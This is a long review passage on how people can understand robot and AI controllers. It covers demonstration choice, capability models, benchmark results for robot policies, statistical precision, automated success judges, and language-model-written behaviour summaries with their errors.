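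One group only read that an update had taken place. The other groups watched the old and new controllers side by side on one board and decided which to keep. The board was the one they had just corrected, a random one, or the one where the controllers' scores differed most. The researchers then checked each decision against the controllers' average scores on 18 boards.

When the new controller was worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference made the right decision 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The corrected board was more useful for judging that board alone. When the update had helped there, people who saw it were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference.

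The three groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them. People who saw the familiar board rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the controller, although it led them to accept most of the harmful updates.

To find the board with the largest difference, the program needed the values participants should place on each ball and each step. It could have used those values to calculate which controller was better and told participants the answer. A home robot would not have such precise information about its owner's preferences. It would have to choose demonstrations by how differently the two versions behave, as Du and colleagues do, and leave the owner to decide which is better.

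### How people extrapolate from examples

The right choice of examples also depends on how viewers use them. The inspection arm, for example, stops for people only when the belt is at full speed. A worker who predicts by looking for a similar case will learn little from clips of these stops about how the arm behaves when the belt is slow. A worker who concludes from the same clips that the arm's goal is to keep people safe will expect it to stop at any speed and could be hurt.

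Isaac Lage, Daphna Lifschitz and colleagues tested both ways of reasoning in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They treat choosing a summary like choosing examples for a student. Given a model M of how the student learns, the program looks for the set T of k examples that maximises

ρ(π̂(T,M), π\*),

where π\* is the real controller, π̂(T,M) is what the student would believe about it after seeing T, and ρ measures how similar the two are.

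In the first model, the student imitates, predicting that the controller will act as it did in similar examples. The program chooses examples one at a time, each time adding the one that leaves the student with the fewest wrong predictions in the remaining states. In the second model, the student infers the controller's goal and predicts the actions that would reach it. Each action the student sees rules out some goals. For example, if the controller walks past a red square to reach a blue one, blue must be worth more to it than red. The program picks short runs that together rule out as many wrong goals as possible.

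In computer simulations, a summary generally worked best when the simulated student reasoned the way the program assumed. The researchers then tested 147 people in two settings. In the first, a controller chose treatments in a simulator of HIV infection, based on six blood measurements shown as bars. The researchers disguised the disease and drug names so that medical knowledge would not help. In the second, a controller moved around a grid of coloured squares, where each colour was worth a different number of points. Each person saw one summary, predicted nine actions in new states and described how they had made their predictions.

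| Share of correct predictions | HIV simulator | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| People, examples chosen for imitation | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| People, examples chosen for inferring goals | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Computer models that matched the summary | 0.67 to 0.78 | 0.78 to 1 |
| Computer models that did not match | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the HIV simulator, 78% of participants described looking for similar cases, and only one person described inferring a goal. They predicted significantly better with the examples chosen for imitation, as the simulations had suggested. In the grid world, 27% inferred goals and 15% imitated, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference there, even among the people who inferred goals.

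In the grid world, accuracy did vary with how people reasoned. Those who inferred goals got 66% of their predictions right, against 27% for those who imitated. The groups had only about 20 and 11 people. People were also not assigned a way of reasoning, so those who paid more attention may have been both more likely to think about goals and more likely to answer correctly.

Even with the better summary, people did far worse than the matching computer models, partly because they paid attention to different things. Some participants thought the controller in the grid world was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered. In the HIV simulator, some compared the overall shape of the bar charts. A program designed on the assumption that people notice the same features it uses may choose examples that confuse them.

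The researchers suspect that people imitate more when a subject is unfamiliar. If so, a new employee and an experienced technician could draw different conclusions from the same clips of the inspection arm, so they might need different clips. Designers therefore cannot judge a set of examples without testing it on the people who will use it. They could ask new employees to predict what the arm will do in other situations, then add a clip for each common mistake. For example, if many of them expect the arm to stop whenever a person is near, designers could add a clip of it pushing a part with someone beside a slow belt.

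## Describing outcomes: what the robot can achieve and where it fails

Some summaries pair a region with an outcome instead of an action. They describe what the robot can bring about there, how often it succeeds and what else may happen. This is useful because a worker who can predict every move of the inspection arm may still not know how many faulty parts end up in the bin. Someone who sends a robot to deliver a cup also usually cares more about whether the cup arrives than about each turn the robot takes.

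### Capability models

A capability model is a list of the things a robot can achieve. Each entry has a goal, the conditions under which the robot can pursue it, and the possible effects with their probabilities. Suppose a robot is holding a cup, and its entry for delivering the cup to a table looks like this:

| Condition | Cup on the table | Robot still holding the cup | Cup broken on the floor |
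|---|---|---|---|
| Path clear | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Path blocked | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

If the path is clear 70% of the time, the robot delivers 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% of cups on the first attempt. Someone whose corridor is always full of boxes should expect 30%, so the overall figure would mislead them.

How the robot fails also matters, because it can try again if it is still holding the cup, but not if the cup is broken. If the path stays clear and each attempt is independent of the last, the robot eventually delivers 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) = 94% of cups. Calculating this requires the 5% breakage rate as well as the 80% success rate.

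The entry does not show the robot's route or how close it comes to people, so someone working beside the robot still needs a description of its actions.

Planning programs have long described single actions by listing their conditions and effects, in formats such as the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A capability model uses the same format to describe what the whole controller achieves, which may take hundreds of actions. A software update can therefore change a robot's capabilities even if its motors and the commands they accept stay the same.

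### Finding capabilities and testing their conditions

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2022), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, wrote a program that builds such a list without knowing in advance what the controller can do. Their main example is a game modelled on The Legend of Zelda. The hero, Link, has to defeat a monster, pick up a key and leave through a door. The controller works with pixels and keystrokes, while the user supplies predicates such as "the monster is alive" and "Link is next to the key". The program then works in four steps:

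1. It gives the controller random tasks and records the states that the controller passes through.
2. It translates these states into the user's predicates and drops consecutive states that look the same. Each remaining change becomes a candidate capability, whose effects are the predicates that changed.
3. It replaces particular objects and places with placeholders, then merges candidates that match. For example, walking up to the key from two different cells becomes one capability.
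4. For each candidate and each predicate, it tests whether the predicate must be true beforehand, must be false or makes no difference. It tests the effects in the same way.

In the fourth step, the program compares two possible descriptions at a time. It looks for a starting state and a series of capabilities for which they predict different results, then checks whether the controller can get from each predicted state to the next. For example, to find out whether the monster must be alive before Link can defeat it, the program starts the game with Link beside a living monster. The target state is the same scene without the monster. The controller reaches it, which rules out the description in which the monster must already be dead.

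Hayes and Shah's system can use only what the record contains, whereas a program that runs its own tests can also try situations missing from it, such as a covered camera, if the simulator allows them.

Verma and colleagues prove that the final list accounts for every change in the recorded runs and that, whenever an entry's conditions hold, some sequence of actions produces its effects. Given unlimited random runs that include every kind of change, the program finds all the capabilities that the predicates can express.

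These proofs assume that actions have no random effects, that the controller can observe the whole state, and that the predicates are detailed enough to describe the robot's capabilities. They also assume that the robot can move between any two states that look the same in the user's vocabulary. If that vocabulary has no predicate for the battery, a robot holding a cup looks the same whether its battery is full or flat. A robot with a flat battery can't get to the charger, so the proofs don't apply, and an entry that lists delivering the cup as a capability could be wrong half the time.

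The researchers tried the program on four simple video games, with some controllers that searched for a solution and others that followed hand-written policies. Larger game boards required more tests. The hand-written policies usually needed more tests than the search controllers because many target states were not on the route the policy would take, but each of their tests was faster.

They also recruited 108 people online for a study with the Zelda-like game. One group read descriptions of six capabilities, and the other read what each keyboard key does. Both groups then saw pairs of images and chose which sequence of capabilities or keystrokes would lead from the first image to the second. After the researchers removed unreliable responses, 43 people remained in the capability group and 41 in the keystroke group. The capability group answered all five questions significantly faster and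 got more of them right.

Part of this advantage comes from the answer options, since "Go next to the key, then pick it up" is easier to follow than a dozen or more keystrokes. The study supports describing behaviour at a higher level, but it did not test whether people could tell where the controller would fail, because these entries contain no probabilities.

The descriptions were long. The one for defeating the monster had four conditions and four effects, including that the monster's cell is empty afterwards. In the extended version of the same paper, all 43 people matched four of the six descriptions to the right short label. For going next to the door, 91% chose correctly. For picking up the key, 84% did, and the rest chose "break key", perhaps because the key disappears from its cell either way. People could therefore mostly understand the descriptions, although they only had to recognise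 a suitable label rather than write their own.

### Effects that depend on chance

Real robots drop things and run out of power. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the approach to effects that depend on chance. In its example, a café robot can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery is charged, and it is in the same place as the item. It then ends up holding the item with probability 0.7, loses its charge with probability 0.2, and changes nothing with probability 0.1.

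This program learns the conditions and effects of a list of commands that the robot must already have, such as "pick item"; it does not discover capabilities itself. A test is a small set of instructions that covers several situations, for instance: if there is an item on the table, pick it up; if you are holding an item, take it to the dishwasher; if you are at the dishwasher, put it in. The robot carries out each set several times (five in the experiments). The program first works out which effects are possible, then estimates the probability of each as the share of attempts in which it occurred.

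With more repetitions, the estimates approach the true probabilities, provided that the user's predicates match those needed to describe the robot and that its effects can be told apart in at least one state. For example, a robot might sometimes knock a spoon off the table while picking up a cup. If the spoon is already on the floor in every test, the tests can't distinguish that effect from an ordinary pick-up.

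To measure how close a learned model is to the real one, researchers use the variational distance,

VD = (1/n) × Σ |P(s′|s,c) − P̂(s′|s,c)|, summed over n test transitions,

where P is the real probability that using capability c in state s leads to state s′, and P̂ is the learned one. If the program estimated the cup robot's probabilities on a clear path as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the distance over these three transitions would be (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.067.

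The distance was close to zero for all five simulated systems tested, including the café robot, a warehouse robot and a lift controller. The program learned from scenes with at most seven objects, and its models remained accurate in larger ones. On the four systems where a comparison was possible, it needed at most 4% as many samples as an earlier method to reach the accuracy at which that method levelled off. The paper does not report testing whether people could use the results.

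### Testing systems built on language models

In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) present a program that discovers what a system can do and models the chance effects of doing it. They apply it to systems that include language models. The program must be able to give the system goals, translate states into predicates and return the simulator to any earlier state. Conditions in the model can now include "or", and pursuing the same goal can have different effects in different situations.

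One example is a robot that vacuums a room. One entry applies if the robot has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or standing at its charger. The room ends up clean and the battery flat with probability 0.5, the room ends up clean and the robot at its charger with probability 0.25, and the room stays dirty and the battery runs flat with probability 0.25. The owner can expect a clean room three times in four, but a flat battery just as often.

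The program keeps two versions of the model. The pessimistic version covers only states in which the program has tried a capability. The optimistic version extends each observed result to every state where the program hasn't observed a different one. Suppose the cup robot has always succeeded with a clear path and the lights on, and always failed with a blocked path and the lights on. The pessimistic version predicts success only in the first situation. The optimistic version treats success as possible everywhere except in the second, including in the dark. The two versions make different predictions about the dark, so the program tests there next.

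To find a good test, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in game-playing programs. It explores sequences of capabilities in a branching tree and estimates how far the two versions' predictions differ along each branch. At each step it follows the capability c with the highest value of

Q(s,c) + κ √(ln N(s) / N(s,c)),

where Q is the estimated disagreement, N(s) is how often the search has reached state s, N(s,c) is how often it has tried c there, and κ is √2. Suppose the search has reached a state 100 times. A capability with a Q of 0.5 after 80 tries scores 0.84, while one with a Q of 0.3 after only five tries scores 1.66. The search therefore explores the second, which might turn out better than it looks. Once it has chosen a plan, it has the real system carry it out 25 times.

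If the predicates are sufficient, the two versions will match after a finite number of observations. If those observations also include every possible effect in every state, the resulting model is correct except for the exact probabilities, which become accurate as the number of runs grows. However, nobody can confirm from the observations alone that no effect is missing. An accident that happens in 1% of attempts has a 78% chance of never occurring in 25 attempts. Both versions would then omit it and still match.

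*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* proves a more general limit. If a capability must hold in every case, such as following a rule without exception, black-box tests of only some cases cannot in general guarantee that it holds in the rest, even if the system is known to be a logic circuit of limited size. When success is measured as an average, guarantees across several environments are sometimes possible, depending on how much the environments differ.

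The program found several surprising weaknesses. The table shows some results for a player in a small grid world, controlled by the language model GPT-4.1-mini, and for a simulated robot arm whose skills Llama-3.1-8B chose.

| System | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-world player | Reach the north-west quarter | 10% success, with a tendency to pick up a key and open a door unnecessarily |
| Grid-world player | Get the blue key from the south-west | 80% success from the north-west, but failure when it starts near the key |
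| Robot arm | Put the green block on the yellow one | About 6% success; it picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |

These language models are small, so the percentages don't indicate what stronger ones can do. But they show why the summary should include conditions, since few people would guess that starting near the key makes it harder to get. The entry for the robot arm is also useful to an engineer. The arm's object detector often mistook the yellow block for the green one when the two were close together.

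Models learned from Bramblett and colleagues' tests had a variational distance about 60% lower than models learned from random tests in the grid world, and 20% lower for the robot arm, whose behaviour was very erratic. But the method needs a lot of simulated time. Some runs had a limit of two days, which would be impractical with a real arm because someone would have to rebuild the tower after each attempt.

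The summaries may also be long. The 2022 program could describe picking up any key with one entry, but when Bramblett and colleagues tried such general entries with the newer systems, the models became inaccurate. The grid-world player could pick up the key from some quarters but not from others that were connected in the same way, so each combination needed its own entry. The researchers did not test whether people could use such a list.

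A capability model can also make a habit look like a limit. One planning program always put block A on block C if nothing was on top of C, and otherwise on B. A reader might conclude that the program can't put A on B while C is free, when this is only how it breaks ties. Bramblett and colleagues describe telling preferences from real constraints as an open question.

### General-purpose robot policies

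Many newer robots run on a general-purpose policy, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, built on networks that already process images and text. Others, called world action models, are built on networks trained to predict how a scene will change. Because the instruction is part of the input, a region has to specify it as well as the surroundings. The claim "it picks up mugs" may be true when the instruction is "pick up the mug" but false when it is "pick up the mug to give to someone", which requires gripping the handle.

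To test such a policy, researchers vary the objects, the layout, the wording of the instruction or what goes wrong during the run, and compare the success rates. They do this because they usually have no list of predicates that covers everything the policy might face. The success rates, together with a classification of the failures, show roughly where the policy works.

In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) built such a test with 7,000 simulated set-ups in homes and other indoor scenes. They kept only set-ups that a planner with full information about the scene could solve, then tested five policies, including π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2, without further training.

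| Task | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object surrounded by others | 2.8% | 18.0% |
| Pick up an object hidden under others | 2.8% | 14.0% |
| Pick up an object inside a container, such as a drawer | 0% | 0% |
| Pack objects from a cluttered scene | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| Pack objects hidden under others | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Pick up an object by the appropriate part | 9.4% | 26.6% |
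| Stack blocks in order of size | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Lift the mug that hides a ball | 0% | 0.3% |

With five or more other objects nearby, every policy succeeded in picking up the target object less than half as often as with none. When failures in a sample of 200 scenes were sorted by type, reaching for the wrong object emerged as a leading cause of failure in clutter and accounted for nearly all of the drop in success. A useful summary would therefore be "it often takes the wrong object when several are close together", from which the owner can work out that it would help to clear some space around the mug.

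The policies did about equally well when told to "pick up the pan", "pick up the hot pan" or "pick up the pan by the handle". Their success rates roughly doubled when the researchers accepted a grip on any part of the object. The policies could therefore often lift the pan, but asking them to use the handle made little difference to whether they did.

In the task with the ball, two mugs drop and one of them covers the ball. The policies had no memory of earlier images, so they had no information about which mug hid the ball. To separate this problem from poor grasping, Guru and colleagues used another grasping program that tried to lift a mug chosen at random, and it succeeded 17.3% of the time. If half of its choices were right, it could lift the chosen mug about 35% of the time. When a second model that stored the ball's position pointed to a mug, success rose to 28.2%, which implies that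 it pointed to the right mug in about four out of five cases. Most of the remaining failures came from failing to lift the mug.

Different policies tended to fail in the same scenes. If the successes of π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2 had been independent, all three would have picked up the surrounded object in around five of 1,000 scenes, but they did so in 38. Guru and colleagues suspect that the cause is the DROID data set, on which all the policies had trained. Only about 17% of a sample of 396 DROID recordings had four or more objects near the target. This explanation is plausible, but some scenes may be harder for any arm, for example because the object is at the edge of its reach. Training the same policy on more cluttered scenes would help distinguish the two explanations.

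These results come from a simulator. The researchers compared them with 295 attempts by real robots to pick up objects in clutter, and the five policies ranked in the same order. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.79. These findings support using the simulator to rank the policies, but with only five policies they are weak evidence that real robots would succeed at similar rates.

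### What happens after something goes wrong

On LIBERO, an older set of simulated tasks, the best policies now succeed nearly every time. Those tests start from a tidy scene, however, and the success rates say little about what a policy does after it has knocked something over. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, ran several policies on LIBERO's 130 tasks, collected the failures that occurred, and used them as starting points for 2,178 new tests. They sorted these into four levels:

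1. Nothing important has changed, for example because the gripper missed the bowl, and the robot only has to try again.
2. The object has moved a little, so the robot has to adjust its movement.
3. The object is no longer usable as it is, and the robot must first put it right.
4. Something else is now in the way, and the robot must move it before continuing.

The table shows the best success rate that any of six policies reached at each level, for four groups of tasks.

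| Task group | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 40.8% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Object | 56.4% | 41.9% | 35.2% | 12.2% |
| Goal | 56.9% | 41.8% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| LIBERO-100 | 39.4% | 20.6% | 17.6% | 0% |

Even the best policies failed to recover from many simple misses, and almost none could clear an obstacle they had put in their own way. Some policies did better at level 3 than at level 2, so the levels do not form a strict scale of difficulty. Seven of the 16 published rates for OpenVLA-OFT are identical to those for π0, a different policy, possibly because of a copying error.

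The low rates also undermine the assumption behind the cup robot's 94%, that repeated attempts are independent. On the spatial tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.6% of the time from a tidy start but only 15.6% of the time after a failure. Some of this difference is due to selection, because scenes in which a policy has already failed are likely to be harder than average. Even so, anyone estimating how often a robot eventually succeeds needs to measure its second attempts separately.

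Policies recovered more often when they processed new images more frequently. Some networks plan a batch of movements and carry them all out before processing the next image, and recovery rates fell as the batch grew from four movements to 32. Training on human demonstrations of recovery also helped modestly. It raised the recovery rate of one policy, GR00T N1.5, from 5.7% to 11.6% on the spatial tasks and from 13.3% to 20.6% on LIBERO-100, but made almost no difference in the other two groups.

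Liu, Zhang and colleagues also report that world action models recover more consistently. They measure consistency as 1 minus the standard deviation of recovery rates across tasks, so a policy that never recovers would get a perfect score of 1. Choosing a robot by this score alone could easily be a mistake, because the two policies that scored best had the lowest recovery rates at level 1 in three of the four groups.

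### How precise a success rate is

A success rate from a few runs can be far from the true one. Suppose a robot delivers six cups in ten attempts. If every success rate p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of each rate afterwards is proportional to

p⁶ × (1 − p)⁴.

Statisticians call this a beta distribution. Its middle 95% runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, so the robot might succeed as rarely as one time in three or as often as four times in five. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to about 0.50 to 0.69.

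Guru and colleagues calculated their intervals this way. With surrounded objects, DreamZero succeeded in 18.0% of 1,000 attempts and MolmoAct2 in 17.2%. Both figures have a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, so the difference is too small to tell which is better. None of the policies retrieved an object from a container in 500 attempts, but the true success rate could still be as high as 0.7%.

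The number of runs limits how detailed a map of failures can be. An engineer who divides 1,000 runs equally among 50 regions has only 20 in each, and 12 successes in 20 give an interval for the success rate of about 0.38 to 0.78. Some regions also look worse or better by chance, so if the engineer reports only the five worst, the robot will probably do better in some of them on a retest. Broader regions give more precise rates but may combine situations in which the robot behaves very differently, as with the clear and blocked paths.

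### Automated judges of success

In a simulator, a program can check whether an object has left the table. With a real robot, a person has to watch each attempt or its recording. Researchers would like to use vision-language models for this work, since they can answer questions about images and videos.

Guru and colleagues tested four such models on recordings of attempts to pick up an object in clutter, using 200 recordings from each of three policies. The models classified each attempt as a success or one of four kinds of failure, and the researchers compared these classifications with human labels.

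| Judge | Average accuracy | Lowest for any policy | Highest for any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 51.6% | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 51.2% | 43.8% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 45.2% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Molmo2 | 28.2% | 19.4% | 37.4% |

The judges often reported that the gripper had touched something when it had touched nothing. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google developed for robots, labelled more than half of DreamZero's successes as failed grasps. Deciding only between success and failure would be easier than choosing among five categories, but mistaking a success for a failed grasp would still be an error.

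Such errors can distort a map of failures without being obvious in the overall success rate. Suppose a judge recognises half of the real successes and mistakes a tenth of the failures for successes. In a cluttered region where the robot succeeds 18% of the time, the judge reports 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 17%. This looks accurate, although nearly half of the reported successes are really failures. In a tidy region where the robot succeeds 60% of the time, it reports only 34%, which makes clutter seem much less important than it is.

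An engineer can correct the rates by checking some of the recordings by hand. If the judge recognises a share a of the successes and wrongly accepts a share b of the failures, a reported rate r corresponds to a true rate of

(r − b) / (a − b).

For the tidy region this gives (0.34 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 60%. The correction works only if a and b are the same in every region. They may differ, since Gemini 3.1 judged 63% of DreamZero's recordings correctly but only 44% of MolmoAct2's. The engineer therefore needs some hand-checked recordings from each region and each policy.

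The same concern applies to how researchers sort failures. In LIBERO-Recover, a smaller model from the Qwen3.5 family found the moment of failure in each video and assigned the level of difficulty. Guru and colleagues set a different task, but the larger model's 45% on it is still a reason to have people check a sample of the levels. The recovery rates do not depend on the model's judgement, because the simulator determines whether the robot finished the task.

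### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles already describe regions of this kind. In its standard J3016, the engineering association SAE International uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a driving system is designed to work, such as the type of road, area, weather, time of day and traffic. For example, the first version of United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, covered driving at up to 60 kilometres per hour on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

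An operational design domain resembles the condition in a capability model, but has no probabilities attached. It describes where the maker intends the system to work, and somebody still has to test how well it works there. The description can't be used to predict how the car would drive outside the domain. The system must therefore detect when it is about to leave the domain and then hand over to a driver or bring the car to a safe stop, depending on its level of automation.

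The maker of a household robot could similarly say that it delivers cups weighing up to half a kilogram, on level floors, when at most one other object is near the cup. An engineer might use the clutter tests to choose the limit on nearby objects, by finding the number at which the success rate becomes unacceptable. If the robot's policy reaches for the wrong object, the robot would also have to count the objects around the cup correctly before it starts, which may be difficult for the same reasons as picking the right one.

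## Summaries written by language models

An engineer who has studied enough test runs can write that a household robot often takes the wrong object when several are close together. A language model can write such sentences directly from a record of the runs, and most people find them easier to read than a list of predicates or a diagram. However, the model can also write equally convincing sentences that the record does not support.

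### How SySLLM works

SySLLM, the system of Admoni and colleagues, works in five steps:

1. It runs the controller in a simulator for a number of episodes, each of which is one complete attempt at the task.
2. At every step, a captioner turns the observation and the action into phrases, such as "a locked door ahead, with a key to the left" and "move forward". The program stores these with the episode number and the reward so far.
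3. It gives the log to a language model with a prompt that describes the task and asks for recurring patterns. If the log is too long to process at once, the model summarises it in pieces and then summarises those summaries.
4. It has the model write several candidate summaries, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
5. It selects one candidate by comparing it with the others.

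For the last step, a second model converts each candidate Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program averages the lists of all K candidates and measures how far each candidate is from that average:

c = (1/K) × Σ φ(Tᵢ), and dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖.

It then ranks the candidates by their distance from the average and takes the middle one, which was the fifth of ten in Admoni and colleagues' 2025 version. They explain that candidates close to the average tend to be general, while distant ones include details that apply only in particular situations. The middle candidate is a compromise between the two. For the inspection arm, the closest candidate might state only that the arm handles parts and reacts to people, while the most distant might focus on one odd run.

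This selection compares the candidates with each other, not with the log. If most of them contain the same mistake, the average contains it too. When a model summarises a log in pieces and then combines them, it may leave out an event as too minor because it occurs in only one piece, even if it is the only time the arm hit somebody.

### How the summaries compared with those of experts

Admoni and colleagues tested SySLLM with GPT-4-turbo on nine controllers. Seven worked in five environments from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and two played Crafter. Three of the seven had the same task, Unlock, which requires finding a key and opening a door. Of these three, one had a wide view of the grid, one could see only a three-by-three area, and one acted at random, as did one of the Crafter controllers.

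The comparison with graduate students' claims covered eight of the nine, with three students for each. Recall is the share of a student's claims that appear in SySLLM's summary, and precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the student accepts. Partial matches count as half.

| Controller | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, wide view | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, narrow view | 0.878 | 0.839 |
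| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, trained | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |

The paper describes recall and precision as consistently above 0.8, but five of the 16 figures are lower. The students also noticed different things. For the Unlock controller with the wide view, the summary included half of one student's claims and 92% of another's.

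The precision figures are probably too high. When the summary contained a claim that a student had not made, the student only had to decide whether to agree with it. The students also worked from nearly the same instructions as the language model, including the task description, so both could have made any mistake those instructions encouraged.

### Preference and identification

In the user study, 192 participants each watched a two-minute video of one of the two trained Unlock controllers, then rated a text summary and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. They rated the text higher on all eight scales, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% preferred it to the clips. The average preference was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the text.

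The identification test, which used all three Unlock controllers, showed no such advantage. Both groups did better than chance, and they did not differ significantly for the wide-view controller (p = 0.31), the random one (p = 0.41) or the narrow-view one (p = 0.39). These results only fail to show a difference, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the text worked equally well or better.

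Some comments suggest that readers took more from the text than it could support. One participant liked that it explained why the controller turned at seemingly random corners. Another believed it had revealed the "code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. The controller was a neural network with no such code. It may have had a habit of turning right, but the log contained only its observations, actions and rewards, so any reason the language model gave for the habit was speculation.

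### Claims that the log does not support

The 2025 version includes the full summary of the wide-view Unlock controller. The summary refers to 70 episodes, although the log contained 50. The prompt gives 70 steps as the maximum length of an episode, which may be the source of the error.

The same summary states that the controller has a limited range of vision and must move closer to distant objects to detect them. According to the paper, this controller could see every cell in the half of the grid in front of it. The prompt instructed the language model to work out the controller's field of vision, "considering it may not see the entire grid", which may have encouraged the mistake.

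According to the summary, the controller also showed no sign of getting stuck. In a separate test of 500 episodes, the controller failed to open the door 7% of the time, so a log of 50 episodes would contain three or four failures on average. The summary does not describe any failures, though an engineer would probably want to read about those first.

Other mistakes come from the captions. Suppose the inspection arm stops for people only when the belt is at full speed, but its captioner leaves out the belt speed. The log then shows that the arm sometimes stopped for a person and sometimes kept pushing, but contains nothing that distinguishes the two cases. The language model could write that the arm is inconsistent, but no prompt would let it find the real rule.

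Admoni and colleagues had to extend their hand-written captioning rules for Crafter to cover the player's health, inventory, nearby threats and achievements. A new kind of robot would also need new rules. The team suggests using vision-language models to caption camera images, but such models that judged recordings of robot arms often reported that the gripper had touched something when it had not.

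A description of the task can also lead a language model to report behaviour that the task implies, whether or not it appears in the log. If the prompt gives the goal as opening a door, the model can write that the controller looks for keys and opens doors without using the log. Admoni and colleagues included random controllers partly to test for this, and the results were mostly reassuring. The summary of the random Unlock controller described its behaviour as unstructured and mentioned that it picked up keys and dropped them again.

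The summary of the random Crafter player was less convincing, although it had the highest precision of the eight. It attributed the player's failures to a poor survival strategy and a lack of learning from past mistakes, but the player was not trying to survive. It also listed frequent inaction as a characteristic, but a player that chooses actions uniformly at random should choose inaction only as often as any other action.

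### Giving the language model a path through a tree

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* presents a method that makes the language model less likely to invent things. It first fits a decision tree to the controller. During this training, the tree sometimes takes control, and the program queries the original controller for the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches. This reduces the risk that small errors lead the tree into unfamiliar states, but it requires black-box access to the controller, so a log of past behaviour is not enough.

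To explain an action, the program follows the tree from the top to the leaf for the current state and turns each test along the way into a sentence, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". The language model receives these sentences, the action, a description of the environment and three sample explanations. It does not receive the rest of the state, so there is less irrelevant information that could end up in its explanation.

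The researchers tested this in a simulated rescue with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. The two followed one of three hand-written behaviours. In Rescue, they dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them. In Search, they explored every room first. In Fixed, they moved in a set pattern and ignored everything else. Some moves fit both Rescue and Search, such as an engineer going east when both rubble and an unexplored room lie that way.

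The table shows how often GPT-4's explanations identified the right behaviour. For Rescue and Search, it covers only these ambiguous moves, with 20 explanations for each method.

| Behaviour | Tree path | Samples of states and actions | No information about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 nearly always described the behaviour one would expect in a rescue, even when it had examples of what the pair had done. SySLLM may have the same problem, because it also relies on recorded observations and actions. However, the examples here were rows of ones and zeros, which are harder for a language model to interpret than captions. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

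### Why the path still explains only one decision

The tree covers the whole state space, but the language model is given only one path through it. Its explanation might be that the engineer is going east because room (2, 2) contains rubble. This leaves out what the engineer does in rooms without rubble, because those cases belong to other leaves.

This limit affected the language model's own predictions. The researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the next action from the explanation it had just written. When a Rescue agent was about to finish its current goal, GPT-4 was right 40% of the time with the tree path and 75% with samples of states and actions. The path explained the move that completed the goal, but rarely contained anything about what came after.

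The method also gives no explanation when the tree and the controller disagree. This is a sensible precaution, but in two other test environments, the tree matched only 78% of the controller's actions (Pacman) and 75% (a small grid world). The other 22% and 25% of decisions would have no explanation, and these may well be the more unusual ones.

To summarise the robot's behaviour, a program could give the language model every path in the tree, along with how many states each path covers and how often it matches the controller. The model would then only have to shorten a description that already covers every region. If the tree had hundreds of leaves, though, the model would have to leave out so much that its summary could again be misleading.

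### Whether people notice invented details

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The researchers found far fewer hallucinations when GPT-4 was given tree paths than when it was given samples of states and actions or no information at all. The samples sometimes led to more hallucinations than no information, apparently because GPT-4 wrote more cautiously when it had nothing to interpret.

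In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), an earlier version of the work, Zhang, Guo and colleagues found hallucinations in half of the explanations based on such samples. They then asked 40 people, who answered 1,106 questions in total, which of two explanations was more helpful. People preferred the tree-path explanations, but hallucinations in the others made no significant difference to their choices.

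The 2025 study had 29 participants, mostly university students, who predicted the next action before and after reading an explanation. According to the appendix, the odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with tree-path explanations as with no explanation, 18 times as high as with samples, and 4 times as high as with a plain list of the tree's tests. The main text gives the same three numbers for different comparisons.

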